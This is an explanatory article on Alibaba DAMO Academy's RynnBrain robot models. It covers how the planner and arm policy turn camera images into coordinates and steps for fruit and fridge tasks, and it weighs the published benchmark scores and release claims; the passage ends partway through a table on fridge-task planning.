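# RynnBrain's robot demonstrations: fruit sorting and multi-step household tasks

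## The February 2026 release and what the videos show

RynnBrain is a family of AI models for robots. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, released it on 10 February 2026 for anyone to download and use for free. A RynnBrain model takes pictures or video together with an instruction or a question, and produces text. The text can contain coordinates, such as the corners of a box around an orange, a point on a handle, or a few points marking an empty patch of table. Other software can then use these coordinates to steer a robot's arm.

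The release included videos of robots doing small household jobs: putting fruit into a basket, picking up oranges, and moving milk from a fridge. These jobs are trivial for a person, but a robot has to recognise the right object, work out the next step, keep track of what it has already done, move an arm, and hold something without dropping or crushing it. Most of what outsiders can learn about how RynnBrain does this comes from two papers rather than the videos. Dang, Guo and colleagues (2026) described the first version in *RynnBrain*, a technical report dated 17 February, a week after the launch. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) described its successor in July in *RynnBrain 1.1*.

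### The launch and its claims

Liu, writing for Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, introduced RynnBrain as an embodied foundation model. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many jobs, and embodied AI perceives and acts through a physical machine. Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star as *Alibaba pushes into robotics AI with open-source ‘RynnBrain’* (2026), presented the release as a challenge to Google and Nvidia. Bloomberg also reported that Chinese companies have mostly published their models openly, while American ones have tended to keep theirs proprietary.

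Claims about RynnBrain's performance varied by outlet. According to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026), Alibaba said that the model outperformed rivals such as Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and set records on 16 benchmarks (fixed sets of scored test questions). Liu made a more modest claim, calling its performance "competitive with" Google's model and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2.

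The technical report by Dang and colleagues doesn't settle the comparison with Google because its main results tables leave out Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They do include Cosmos-Reason2 and Gemini 3 Pro, Google's general-purpose model at the time. The largest RynnBrain model beat Gemini 3 Pro by 74.5 to 48.8 on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning over video, but lost by 46.3 to 70.5 on ERQA, a set of questions from Google's own robotics team. Both tests consist of questions about images or video, and neither involves moving a robot arm.

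Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model*, relayed a more specific claim that a robot that breaks off one task to do another can remember where it left off and resume the first. This ability does not appear in the surviving descriptions of the videos.

There was little outside comment. Jungco (2026), in *Alibaba Launches RynnBrain AI Model for Robots*, summarised the coverage for the technology site eWeek and cited one economist, Charlie Zheng, who had spoken to the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post. Zheng called the model a leap for Chinese developers but said Alibaba's position would also depend on whether industry used such models.

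### From camera to motor, with one orange

Suppose an orange is on a table next to a basket, and someone tells the robot to put the orange in the basket. In a system of the kind DAMO describes, separate parts handle the task in sequence.

The process starts with a camera image, which is a grid of coloured pixels with none yet labelled as part of an orange.

The picture and the instruction go to the planner, the model that interprets the scene and generates the next step. DAMO's planner, RynnBrain-Plan, is a vision-language model, which takes text and images or video as input and produces text, so its whole output is a sentence with the coordinates written into it. Dang and colleagues put every image on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the camera's resolution. If the picture is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, and the middle of the orange is 640 pixels from the left edge and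 432 from the top, the planner should place it at (500, 600). Its sentence would then amount to "pick up the orange", with the corners of a box around the fruit and (500, 600) as the point for the gripper to aim at.

Roboticists call that spot an affordance point, and they use "grounding" as the general term for linking words to places in an image. For the second half of the job, the planner would mark a placement area, a few points in the free space inside the basket.

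A second model, the policy, has to turn the planner's sentence into motion. DAMO's policy is called RynnBrain-VLA (vision-language-action). In the February version, it receives the planner's step with its coordinates, the picture from the start of the task, the current views from three cameras and the robot's current state. It returns an action chunk, a short series of future movements predicted all at once. Dang and colleagues built it on the smallest RynnBrain model to keep the delay between camera input and movement short.

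The last link is the motor controller. Motors need new commands far more often than a large model can produce them, so ordinary control software fills the gaps. In the system Li and colleagues describe for the July version, one loop runs 30 times a second and manages timing and which source of commands is in control. Another runs 200 times a second, calculates positions between the policy's predicted movements and sends them on. A final layer translates the commands for the particular robot's joints and fingers, and sends the robot's state back to the policy.

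The planner can then use new camera images to select the next step. Once the gripper is holding the orange, that step would be to place it in the basket.

Because the planner and the policy do separate jobs, it is hard to tell from a video what caused a failure. If an orange ends up on the floor, the planner may have boxed the wrong object, the policy may have missed the point it was given, or the fingers may have slipped. Successes are no easier to attribute, since a good policy can correct for a slightly misplaced point.

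### The model family

DAMO built RynnBrain by further training Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's general vision-language model, on close to 20 million examples. According to a table by Dang and colleagues, 7.26 million of those, more than a third, taught the models to locate objects, free areas, affordance points, movement paths and grasps. Only 0.16 million, under one per cent, were planning examples. The base models' main ability is therefore locating things, and later training turned some of them into specialists.

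The base models come in three sizes. Each model's name gives its number of parameters, the values set during training, in billions (B). The largest, 30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, so it needs less computation than if it used them all.

| Model | Size tested in February | Job | In the launch list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain | 2B, 8B, 30B-A3B | Answers questions about images and video; gives points, boxes and paths | Yes |
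| RynnBrain-Plan | 8B, 30B-A3B | Names the next step of a task, with coordinates | Yes |
| RynnBrain-Nav | 8B in the main test | Guides a robot through a building by moving forward, turning or stopping | Yes |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 8B | Reasons in text and coordinates by turns ("chain of point") | Yes |
| RynnBrain-VLA | 2B | Predicts the movements of an arm | No |

RynnBrain-Nav and RynnBrain-CoP matter little for sorting fruit or taking milk from the fridge. RynnBrain-Nav chooses among moves of 30 centimetres and turns of 15 degrees, so it can guide a robot to the kitchen but can't make it pick up a carton. The household tasks depend on the planner and the policy, and the policy is the only model missing from the launch list.

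### Whether DAMO published the arm-moving model

On the project page published with the launch, Dang and colleagues name three specialised models: Plan, Nav and CoP. Liu names the same three. A week later, the technical report listed a fourth, RynnBrain-VLA. The evidence suggests that DAMO built and tested this model but did not release it, rather than that someone forgot to add a late model to the page.

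One clue is arithmetic. Caixin Global and Zhang both report that DAMO opened seven models. Three base models, RynnBrain-Plan in its two tested sizes, and one each of RynnBrain-Nav and RynnBrain-CoP make seven. RynnBrain-VLA would make eight. (The breakdown is an inference from the sizes in the technical report, but it fits.)

On the project page for the launch, Dang and colleagues present RynnBrain's planning as a help to "downstream VLA models". This wording implies that the policy is separate from the product and that the user supplies it.

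In the July release, too, Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain1.1-9B*, a model page on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists real-robot control through RynnBrain-VLA as one of the new features of version 1.1, but the page's download table contains only three base models. Li and colleagues likewise write that they "release" the three sizes and "develop" RynnBrain-VLA.

Dang and colleagues state in the technical report that all code, model checkpoints and benchmarks are public, and they describe releasing the full family under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's trained weights, so read literally, the statement covers RynnBrain-VLA too. But no list of downloads in DAMO's launch or July material includes it, and an itemised list is stronger evidence than a general statement in an introduction. DAMO most probably did not release the weights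 of RynnBrain-VLA in February, and they were not among the July downloads either.

The download includes the part that picks out the orange and marks where to grasp it, but anyone hoping to repeat the videos at home would need to get the part that reaches for it elsewhere. DAMO did publish its training method. Dang and colleagues took the 2B model, added small input and output layers for movements, and trained it for 60,000 steps on recordings of a person steering a robot arm (teleoperation). The recordings covered six pick-and-place tasks with three different objects. A laboratory with a robot arm could train its own version, but it would be a different policy from DAMO's and might have a different success rate.

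### What was filmed

DAMO's project page has a row of video clips under the heading "Real-Robot Demos", separate from its skill and navigation demonstrations. The only accompanying text is an invitation to click for a larger view, so any label about speed or control would have to appear in the clips themselves.

Jungco gives a second-hand account of the fruit video, drawing on the American broadcaster CNBC, and describes a robot that identified fruit and placed it into a basket. Viewers can see the robot place the fruit, but they have to infer that it identified the fruit from where the gripper goes. The article's illustration of a robot handling packages is not evidence of what the robot did, since the caption credits Nano Banana, Google's image generator.

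The evidence for the orange demonstration is weaker. Intelligibberish's *Alibaba's RynnBrain*, a post on a small website, describes a robotic arm that counts oranges, picks them up and puts them in a basket. An arm's movements don't show counting, so a voice or on-screen caption may give the number, or the writer may have taken the counting from a description of the task. The post doesn't specify. This may also be the same clip as the fruit video, since both accounts end with fruit in a basket.

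The milk demonstration is the worst documented of the three. Jungco describes only the fruit, while Liu and Bloomberg's story in The Star mention no video. The sources do not state whether the robot opened the fridge door itself, how it held the milk or where it put it down.

| Video | Publisher | Robot | Steps described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | DAMO Academy, by implication | "A robot", no make given | Places fruit into a basket (Jungco) |
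| Oranges | Not stated | "A robotic arm", no make given | Picks up oranges and places them in a basket, with some form of counting (Intelligibberish) |
| Milk | Not stated | Not stated | None beyond the task itself |

For all three videos, the robot's instruction, the running time, the playback speed, the degree of autonomy and the RynnBrain model used are also not stated.

The most awkward omission is the model's exact name. "RynnBrain" might mean RynnBrain-Plan directing RynnBrain-VLA, the complete chain described above, or it might equally mean DAMO's planner directing another developer's policy. The footage would look much the same in either case. Viewers also cannot tell from a clip alone whether the robot worked unaided or how many attempts came before.

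The technical report also includes picture sequences, with better labels. One shows a multi-step task in which RynnBrain-Plan specifies the steps and RynnBrain-VLA carries them out. DAMO's trials of this full chain used a Franka, a single robot arm common in research laboratories. In two other sequences, a human expert carries out RynnBrain-Plan's steps using a Universal Manipulation Interface, a handheld gripper, so that errors in a robot's control policy don't affect the test of the planning.

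Dang and colleagues used that second arrangement to score a fruit-sorting task, which they call Object Classification. The planner had to direct a person to sort fruit on a table into rows by type. Harder versions required sorting the fruit on either side of a mug, and the hardest required leaving the fruit already in a bowl untouched. Because a person moved the fruit, the scores are evidence about RynnBrain-Plan's choice of steps, not about a robot's ability to grip fruit. Dang and colleagues don't connect any of these sequences with the launch videos, so it would be wrong to fill the blanks in the table above with the Franka or the human helper.

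### Later releases

RynnBrain was not Alibaba's only robotics effort, and the company had a newer version out within half a year.

- 8 October 2025: Justin Lin, technology lead at Qwen, the Alibaba unit behind the models of that name, announced a small team for robotics and embodied AI inside Qwen, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025).
- 10 February 2026: DAMO Academy released RynnBrain.
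- 17 February 2026: the date on the technical report, which added RynnBrain-VLA to the family.
- June 2026: Alibaba presented its Qwen-Robot suite. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils AI models for robots as China’s focus shifts to agents* speaks of the company's first suite of AI models for robots and puts RynnBrain, by then four months old, at its centre.
- 16 July 2026: DAMO released the RynnBrain 1.1 models in sizes of 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B. They start from Qwen3.5, a later generation of Alibaba's models. This is the newest entry in the news list that Alibaba DAMO Academy keeps on the model page.
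- 31 July 2026: the date on the RynnBrain 1.1 report. In it Li and colleagues describe a new RynnBrain-VLA running on three quite different machines: the Unitree G1 humanoid, the two-armed Astribot-S1, and a pair of Tianji arms with many-jointed Wuji hands.

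## Perception: finding the right fruit and the right place to put it

Every arm movement in RynnBrain's chain starts from a position in an image. If the planner puts the affordance point for an orange on the bowl beside it, even a good policy will reach for the bowl.

To avoid that, the system has to work out from the camera images what each object is, which object the instruction means, where that object is, and where there is free space to put it. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, and RynnBrain's scores on them differ a lot.

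### Six oranges and a crowded fridge

Telling an orange from a bowl is the easiest part for a current vision-language model, and Qwen3-VL could do it before DAMO trained it further. RynnBrain-Object, DAMO's own test of object knowledge, is more demanding. The model answers questions about the material, shape, state or size of an object marked in a video frame, or about how many there are, and GPT-4o grades the answers. Dang and colleagues report a score of 71.2 for the 8B model, against 41.8 for Qwen3-VL at the same size. They give no separate score for counting, which one account says the orange video demonstrates.

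Choosing the right object gets difficult when several look alike. The instruction "pick up the orange" is clear when there is one orange on the table, but ambiguous when there are six. If the job is to clear the table, any orange will do, but the planner and the policy still have to target the same one next. Coordinates solve this because only one orange is at, say, (500, 600).

DAMO's main argument for putting coordinates into the plan is that plans in words alone can fail when a scene contains several identical objects. Dang and colleagues had Gemini write such plans and π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, carry them out. They report that the robot often grasped or placed the wrong thing in these scenes. They don't say how often, and they changed both the planner and the policy, so the missing coordinates may not be the whole explanation.

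In a more controlled test, every policy received its instruction in the same format, with coordinates. The scenes contained four or six objects of two kinds, and each policy had ten attempts at each of three tasks. RynnBrain-VLA's gripper touched the correct object first in 97% of attempts, compared with 57% for π0.5 after extra training. But a plain Qwen3-VL, turned into a policy in the same way as RynnBrain-VLA, touched the correct object first every time. Qwen3-VL did not have the pretraining on pointing tasks that DAMO credits for RynnBrain-VLA's accuracy, so any benefit from that pretraining must have come after the choice of object.

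A bowl full of oranges may also be unusual in DAMO's own training data. When Dang and colleagues made object questions from their indoor videos, they kept at most two objects of each category per video to reduce repetition. Many of the other examples came from public datasets, which may well include more crowded scenes.

Half-hidden fruit causes a different problem. If a bowl covers half of an orange, the middle of the visible part is not the middle of the fruit. The affordance point has to be on the part the camera can see, but the gripper needs room around the whole orange. A milk carton behind two others is even harder to locate because perhaps only a strip of its top is visible. If the front cartons hide it completely, the robot can't find it in that image and has to move something, change its viewpoint or use an earlier view.

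RynnBrain can do a version of the last of these. Given a video, it names a frame and then gives a position in that frame, so it can choose a moment when the object was in clear view. However, if the camera has moved since then, the coordinates may be wrong for the current frame. DAMO's published scores don't separate partly hidden objects from fully visible ones, so there is no way to tell how quickly accuracy drops as an orange disappears behind a bowl.

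Finding free space is one of RynnBrain's weaker areas. Free space has no outline or colour of its own, so a model has to work out which areas are empty, whether a gap is large enough, and whether it is in the place specified in the instruction. The free space in a basket also changes with every orange the robot adds.

### How a position becomes text

RynnBrain produces coordinates the same way it produces words, by choosing the next token (the basic unit of a language model's output), rather than with a separate part for measuring positions. This works because the coordinates are integers from 0 to 1000, so the model chooses from a limited set instead of a continuous range.

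The drawback is that the standard training method rewards the model for giving the correct token a high probability, regardless of how far off a wrong number is. If the right answer is 500, then 501 and 900 count as equally wrong.

The table shows the main types of output, using the orange and basket from the earlier example. The numbers are illustrative.

| Output | What RynnBrain writes | Example |
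|---|---|---|
| Box | Two opposite corners | (467, 541), (533, 659) |
| Affordance point | One point on the object | (500, 600) |
| Placement area | Points inside the free region | (720, 640), (750, 655), (735, 690) |
| Trajectory | Up to ten points, in order | (500, 600), (560, 430), (680, 440), (735, 655) |

Other software uses the labels around the numbers to identify the type of output. Grasps have their own format, which includes the gripper's angle. The orange is round, but its box is 66 units wide and 118 units high because 1,000 units span both the image's 1,280-pixel width and its 720-pixel height.

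For planning, Dang and colleagues use a more restricted format that allows only one point for a placement area, so the policy receives a spot in the basket but no information about how much room is around it.

How precise are these numbers in practice? It depends on the camera and the distance. Suppose that the image is 1,280 pixels wide, the orange is 0.8 metres away, and the camera has a focal length of 900 pixels. (The focal length describes the camera's magnification. Dividing the distance by it gives the width that one pixel covers at that distance.) One horizontal unit is 1.28 pixels, so it covers

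1.28 × 0.8 m ÷ 900 ≈ 1.1 mm.

The grid is therefore fine enough for fruit, and any serious error will come from the model's choice of number. An error of 20 units is about 23 mm, so a point aimed at the middle of an orange 75 mm wide would still land on the fruit, but well towards one side. With an error of 33 units, the point would miss. The same number of units also covers more millimetres at a greater distance. From 1.6 metres, 20 units would be about 46 mm, enough to miss the orange.

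Image resolution can also be a limit. In their video tests, Dang and colleagues used up to 512 frames and at most about 25 million pixels per video. A 512-frame clip would therefore have at most about 49,000 pixels per frame, or roughly 296 by 166 in widescreen. The orange, 84 pixels wide in the full image, would shrink to about 20 pixels. One coordinate unit would then be less than a third of a pixel, so the last digit of a coordinate wouldn't mean much.

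Single images have a far higher size limit. DAMO also raised the minimum size to about a million pixels for two outside tests that need precise pointing, RefSpatial-Bench and ShareRobot. If someone runs the downloaded model on small images to save time, it may point less accurately than the published scores suggest.

### The missing depth

A point in a flat image gives a direction from the camera but not a distance. An orange 75 mm wide at 0.8 metres takes up as much of the image as a 150 mm pomelo at 1.6 metres. The planner could mark both at (500, 600), and the arm would have to reach twice as far for the pomelo.

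One solution is to measure the distance, for instance with a depth camera. Suppose it reads 0.8 metres at (500, 600). That point is in the middle of the image horizontally and 72 pixels below the middle vertically. Multiplying 72 by 0.8 and dividing by 900 gives 0.064, so the orange is straight ahead and 64 mm below the camera's line of sight. If the software also knows how the camera is mounted relative to the arm, it can calculate where to send the gripper. A small error in the point can cause a large error in the result, because if the point is just beyond the edge of the orange, the camera measures the distance to whatever is behind it.

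The alternative is to let the policy learn depth from training. Several cameras film the orange from different angles, and its position in each image changes with its distance. A policy trained on enough recorded movements can learn how far to reach without calculating a distance in metres.

In February, the inputs to DAMO's arm system, RynnBrain-VLA, included three camera views but no separate depth reading. In July, Li and colleagues wrote that the policy has to infer depth itself when it receives a point and an angle for a grasp.

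Depth matters more for the fridge than for the table, because reaching in for milk can move the gripper mostly along the camera's line of sight. With the camera described above, a gripper that moves 40 cm sideways at a distance of 0.8 metres crosses 450 pixels. If it moves 40 cm straight forward along the centre of the view, its position in the image doesn't change. In *RynnUnify*, a DAMO paper on a newer model, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) discarded training examples of movement paths shorter than 20 pixels in the image, including movements that were mostly towards or away from the camera.

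### The 3D boxes in version 1.1

Only the 2B and 9B models of RynnBrain 1.1 can estimate depth directly. They take one image, a description of the object and the camera's intrinsics (its focal length and related values). They return nine numbers, three each for the centre, dimensions and orientation of a box. These are in metres and radians, and the models again write them as integers.

A single image can be enough to estimate how far away a fruit is. Suppose the model has learned that oranges are about 75 mm wide. If one is 84 pixels wide in the picture, it should be about 0.8 metres away. But oranges vary in size. A 65 mm orange 0.8 metres away looks smaller, so a model that relied only on the usual size would place it at 0.92 metres, 12 cm too far. Other clues, such as where the fruit touches the table, can reduce this error.

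Li and colleagues tested the boxes on two public image sets. SUN RGB-D contains indoor scenes, and WildDet3D-Bench covers a much wider range of objects. Higher scores are better.

| Model | SUN RGB-D | WildDet3D-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain 1.1 2B | 34.28 | 17.36 |
| RynnBrain 1.1 9B | 41.12 | 23.44 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER | 48.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 32.5 | – |
| WildDet3D, a specialist detector | – | 22.6 |

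These are good results for small general models, but they don't show that the boxes are accurate enough for picking fruit. Under AP@15, the SUN RGB-D measure, a box counts as correct when its overlap with the true box is at least 15% of their combined volume. For a 75 mm cube around an orange, the estimate could be 55 mm too near or too far and still count as correct, but a gripper aimed there would probably miss the orange.

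The training data also favours larger objects, so for now the feature looks more useful for locating large items such as fridges than small ones such as oranges. Li and colleagues removed small objects from the manually checked part of their 3D data, and they illustrate the results with beds, tables and chairs. They added 1.85 million synthetic images with exact 3D boxes, but those cover only 928 different objects.

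### Reasoning with points

RynnBrain-CoP, the "chain of point" model, reasons about locations in writing and inserts coordinates as it goes. If asked for the orange behind the mug, it might mark the mug, then the fruit near it, then an affordance point. Marking each object in the picture is meant to tie the reasoning to things that are there and make the model less likely to invent an object.

Dang and colleagues trained it in two stages. In the first, a much larger Qwen model wrote out reasoning for existing location questions, and human annotators added boxes and points for the objects it mentioned. RynnBrain then learned to imitate these examples. In the second stage, the model produced five answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Points closer to the target earned higher scores. DAMO used 30,000 questions, mostly of medium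 difficulty.

In one of DAMO's examples, the instruction is to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of a sofa. The model's written reasoning mentions two patterned pillows but gives a box for only one. It then gives the same box for the pillow on the far left, and the final point, (347, 369), is well inside that box. The answer looks sensible, but without a box for the other pillow, the reasoning doesn't show the comparison that should have decided between them.

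In another example, the model has to move black chopsticks from a container to a rack. Its box for the chopsticks ends at 206 on the horizontal scale, and its written reasoning has the movement starting from them. The path it produces starts at 258, outside the box. Even in the examples DAMO chose to publish, the final coordinates evidently do not always agree with the written reasoning.

RynnBrain-CoP scored higher than the ordinary 8B model on trajectories (71.2 versus 64.5) and placement areas (59.6 versus 56.2), but about the same on affordance points (90.3 versus 90.4). Writing out the steps seems to help much more when an answer involves several places than when it is a single point.

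DAMO also presents RynnBrain-CoP as better than Gemini 3 Pro on all three tasks, but for areas and trajectories that depends on which Gemini scores one uses. In the comparison of reasoning models, Dang and colleagues report 50.7 for Gemini on areas and 60.6 on trajectories. In their main results table, they report 61.5 and 72.0 for Gemini on tests with the same names, which would put it slightly ahead of RynnBrain-CoP on both.

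### What the main scores measure

Four results for the February 8B model matter most for the fruit and milk tasks. Three come from RynnBrain-Bench, DAMO's own benchmark of 12,000 questions about 3,616 indoor video clips. In each of the three, the model must choose a suitable frame before it gives a position, and it scores zero if it chooses a wrong one.

RynnBrain-Grounding tests whether the model can put a box around the right object. The 8B model scored 81.6, against 62.8 for Qwen3-VL. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. A box of the right size can therefore be off to the side by up to a third of its width, or 25 mm on the 75 mm orange. So the 8B model usually found the object, but the test didn't require it to locate the centre precisely.

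On RynnBrain-Affordance it scored 90.4, which sounds close to perfect. The scoring is very lenient, though. If *d* is the average distance between the model's points and the nearest correct ones, the score is

exp(−*d*).

The scores only make sense if the full width of the image counts as 1. An error of 20 units is then a distance of 0.02, which scores 98. A model that always pointed to the centre of the image would score about 69 on average if it had the right frame and the targets were spread evenly. If RynnBrain had chosen the right frame every time, its score of 90.4 would mean a typical error of about 100 units, more than the width of the orange in the worked example. Wrong frames probably account for part of the shortfall, so the true error is likely smaller, but the score alone doesn't show by how much.

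By the same arithmetic, the improvement over Qwen3-VL is larger than it looks. An increase from 82.9 to 90.4 would mean the typical error fell from about 190 units to 100, again assuming the right frame.

RynnBrain-Area measures the share of the model's points that fall inside the correct free region. The 8B model scored 56.2, far better than Qwen3-VL's 30.0, but a robot that relied on one such point would often put the orange in the wrong place. Some of the errors again come from choosing the wrong frame, which wouldn't matter when the robot sees the basket in a single current image.

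In RefSpatial-Bench, a test from an outside group, the model must mark a point in a single image from a description that depends on how objects are arranged. The description might be "the cup to the left of the plate nearest the window". The 8B model scored 59.2 and Qwen3-VL 53.4, a much smaller gain than on DAMO's own tests.

The difference isn't surprising, since DAMO collected the videos for RynnBrain-Bench itself and prepared the questions with the same methods as its training data. The benchmark is therefore closer to RynnBrain's training data than to its rivals'. RefSpatial-Bench was made by an outside group, so it is more independent, though not entirely, because RynnBrain also trained on a dataset that group made to teach this skill.

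RynnBrain's pointing looks weaker on ShareRobot-Affordance, another outside test. Its 8B model scored 44.7, ahead of Qwen3-VL's 37.0, but at the larger size RynnBrain scored 43.2 and Qwen3-VL 47.2. The scoring may differ from DAMO's, so 44.7 and 90.4 are not directly comparable, but the lower score makes the problem look much further from solved.

### Against Gemini 3 Pro, and after the July update

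The table compares the February models with Gemini 3 Pro and adds the July results from Li and colleagues. The Gemini column uses DAMO's February figures.

| Test | Built by | 8B | 30B-A3B | 1.1 9B | 1.1 122B-A10B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Grounding | DAMO | 81.6 | 83.9 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 59.2 |
| RynnBrain-Affordance | DAMO | 90.4 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 86.0 |
| RynnBrain-Area | DAMO | 56.2 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
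| RefSpatial-Bench | Outside group | 59.2 | 59.2 | 67.2 | 79.1 | 65.5 |
| ERQA | Google | 46.8 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 54.3 | 70.5 |

RynnBrain's clearest win in February was in drawing boxes, at 83.9 to 59.2. Some of that gap may come from the answer format. RoboBrain 2.0 (another robotics model) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 0.0 on this test. They probably failed to give the frame and the box in the required format, since it is hard to believe that neither could find a single object in an indoor video. DAMO's results for the same Gemini model also changed between the two papers, for example from 44.6 in February to 58.4 in July on RynnBrain-Object.

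The July release improved most on RefSpatial-Bench, where the largest model scored 79.1 and overtook Gemini. Scores for identifying placement areas barely improved. Even the 122B model remained slightly behind Gemini on DAMO's own test, which suggests that a bigger model alone won't fix the problem.

The results are more encouraging on another test of free space, RoboSpatial, which also comes from outside DAMO. It includes requests for points in an empty area, such as the space to the left of a vacuum cleaner. On this pointing part, Li and colleagues report 60.1 for the February 8B model and 69.7 for its July successor, the 9B model, against 27.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. RynnBrain may therefore be better at finding a gap in a single image than its RynnBrain-Area scores suggest. But on RoboSpatial's question-and-answer part, the 9B model scored 68.0, down from the 8B model's 80.0.

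The loss on ERQA matters most because its questions are multiple-choice, so a model can't earn marks just by knowing how to write coordinates. The 122B model narrowed but didn't close the gap to Gemini. Qwen3.5, which DAMO used to build the 122B model, scored 62.0 before DAMO's training and 54.3 after it. The extra training improved pointing but seems to have weakened some general reasoning about robots.

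*ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026), a paper on a rival robotics model, reports a similar result. RynnBrain 1.1 9B averaged 56.2 on six sets of questions about tasks and their steps, while the Qwen3.5 model it was built on averaged 57.1.

The July tables also include Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the Google model that Alibaba claimed in its launch publicity to have outperformed. It scored 54.8 on ERQA and 48.5 on RefSpatial-Bench. The February 30B model did better on spatial pointing but worse on ERQA, which Google designed, so Alibaba's claim was true for some tests and false for at least one.

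### Tests by other groups

*ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026), an earlier paper from the same rival group, contains the most useful outside check on RynnBrain's pointing. It compares the February 8B model with a dozen others. Many of the RynnBrain figures match DAMO's exactly, including 59.2 on RefSpatial-Bench and 46.8 on ERQA, so the group probably copied them. Two others have an asterisk, which in papers like this usually means the group ran the test itself.

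One of these is PointArena, which tests how well a model can point to things from a description. RynnBrain scored 65.8, compared with 68.5 for the group's own model and 62.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is decent independent support for its general pointing ability.

The other is RoboAfford, which tests whether a model can find the parts of a scene that a robot should act on. RynnBrain scored only 50.3, compared with 84.0 for Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano and 80.0 for Embodied-R1.5, an open robotics model. In a separate comparison, *RoboPIN* (2026) reports 70.1 for Qwen3-VL 4B, a smaller relative of the model that DAMO started from. Both papers report 69.8 for MiMo-Embodied, so they appear to use the same scale.

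This result is strange because RynnBrain's training data included hundreds of thousands of examples from the RoboAfford project. The rival group may have used a prompt that didn't suit RynnBrain, which relies on precise instructions about the format of its answer. A general formatting problem seems less likely given the good PointArena score. DAMO's training may also have made the model worse at this kind of question.

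*ACE-Brain-0.5* also lists very low scores for RynnBrain on two tests of finding objects in 3D scenes, 5.4 on ScanRefer and 8.1 on Multi3DRef. These scores deserve little weight. Cosmos3-Nano and RoboBrain 2.0 have exactly the same two scores, which suggests that none of the three models gave usable answers, and the February RynnBrain had no format for 3D boxes. The RoboAfford result is harder to dismiss, because the planner has to find where to grip every orange. Anyone could rerun that test with DAMO's own prompt, since the 8B weights are free to download.

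## Planning: turning an instruction into single steps

Planning means choosing the robot's next step, given the goal and the current scene. To put oranges in a basket, a robot needs to know more than where the oranges and the basket are. It should pick up an orange if its gripper is empty, or put the orange in the basket if it is already holding one.

Planning is also separate from movement. Putting the orange in the basket is the right step whether the arm comes in from the side or from above, even if the fingers then drop the orange. A robot can move smoothly while carrying out the wrong step, such as lifting the orange back out of the basket.

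In DAMO's examples, a step is usually one action on one object, such as opening a door or picking up a bottle. The policy handles anything finer, such as shifting the gripper three centimetres to the left. Each orange therefore takes two steps, and six oranges take twelve. If a planner chose each step correctly 97% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would complete all twelve in about 69% of attempts. A planner that receives a new image before each step can do better, because it can detect an orange still on the table and try again.

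### One step, one sentence

The prompt that Dang and colleagues used to train planning asks for a single complete sentence with coordinates embedded in it. With the orange and basket from earlier, two successive outputs would look roughly like this (the numbers are illustrative, and labels around each group of numbers are left out):

> Pick up the affordance (500, 600) of the object (467, 541), (533, 659).
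>
> Place the object (470, 300), (536, 418) on the area (735, 655).

In each sentence, the verb gives the action and the coordinates identify the objects involved; the words "orange" and "basket" don't appear. The box in the second sentence is higher in the image because the gripper has lifted the orange by then.

Dang and colleagues illustrate the format with a task close to the milk video, "Open the fridge to get the drink". Their example has three steps:

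| Action | Point | Box around the object | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | (420, 350), affordance | (405, 14), (805, 480) | Left |
| Pick up | (870, 390), affordance | (851, 358), (890, 601) | Left |
| Place | (330, 890), placement area | (804, 250), (905, 470) | Not named |

The coordinates make sense for a fridge. The point for opening is very near the left edge of its box, where a door handle might be. The point for picking up the drink is near the top of a tall, narrow box, which suggests the neck of a bottle.

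The example names an arm because the training prompt specifies a two-armed robot. The printed prompt also seems to include a fixed instruction by mistake. It follows the slot for the user's goal and says to put thin pens in a holder and line up thick ones, apparently left over from one of DAMO's desk-tidying tasks. A fruit-sorting prompt copied word for word from the printed version would therefore also include the instruction about pens.

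### When "the orange" could be any of four

Coordinates help a policy reach for one particular orange among several. They matter even more when an instruction treats identical oranges differently.

Suppose there are three loose oranges on a table and a fourth in a bowl. The robot has to arrange the loose ones in a row and leave the bowl alone. A planner that writes only in words might produce "pick up the orange" three times. If the policy picked at random, its chance of taking a loose orange would be three in four the first time. It would then fall to two in four, because the orange already in the row still looks like any other orange, and finally to one in four. The chance of getting all three right is

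3/4 × 2/4 × 1/4 = 3/32,

or about 9%. A real policy wouldn't pick at random, and might favour the nearest orange, but the sentence gives it no reason to favour the right one.

A more detailed description, such as "pick up the orange between the mug and the edge of the table", could help, but the policy would still have to identify that orange, and the planner would have to generate a new description whenever the fruit moved. Placement is also hard to describe, since "put it in the row" doesn't specify which end or how large a gap to leave.

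Purely numerical plans also have drawbacks. *Rethinking Intermediate Representation for VLM-based Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a trade-off between two ways for a vision-language model to instruct a robot. Predefined skill words are easy for the model to use, but someone has to design new ones for new tasks. Instructions built from points and axes are more flexible but often become too complex.

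RynnBrain-Plan's format combines ordinary verbs for actions with coordinates for locations. That is probably enough for moving fruit, where the plan mainly has to specify which orange to take and where to put it. But when the robot has to open a fridge, the point on the handle doesn't indicate which way the door swings or how far to pull it, so the policy has to infer both from the verb and the camera images.

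### Getting the milk out of the fridge

Suppose a robot is told to move the milk from a closed fridge to the table and then close the fridge door. A sensible plan has four steps, each with conditions that must be met before the robot starts it.

| Step | What must hold first |
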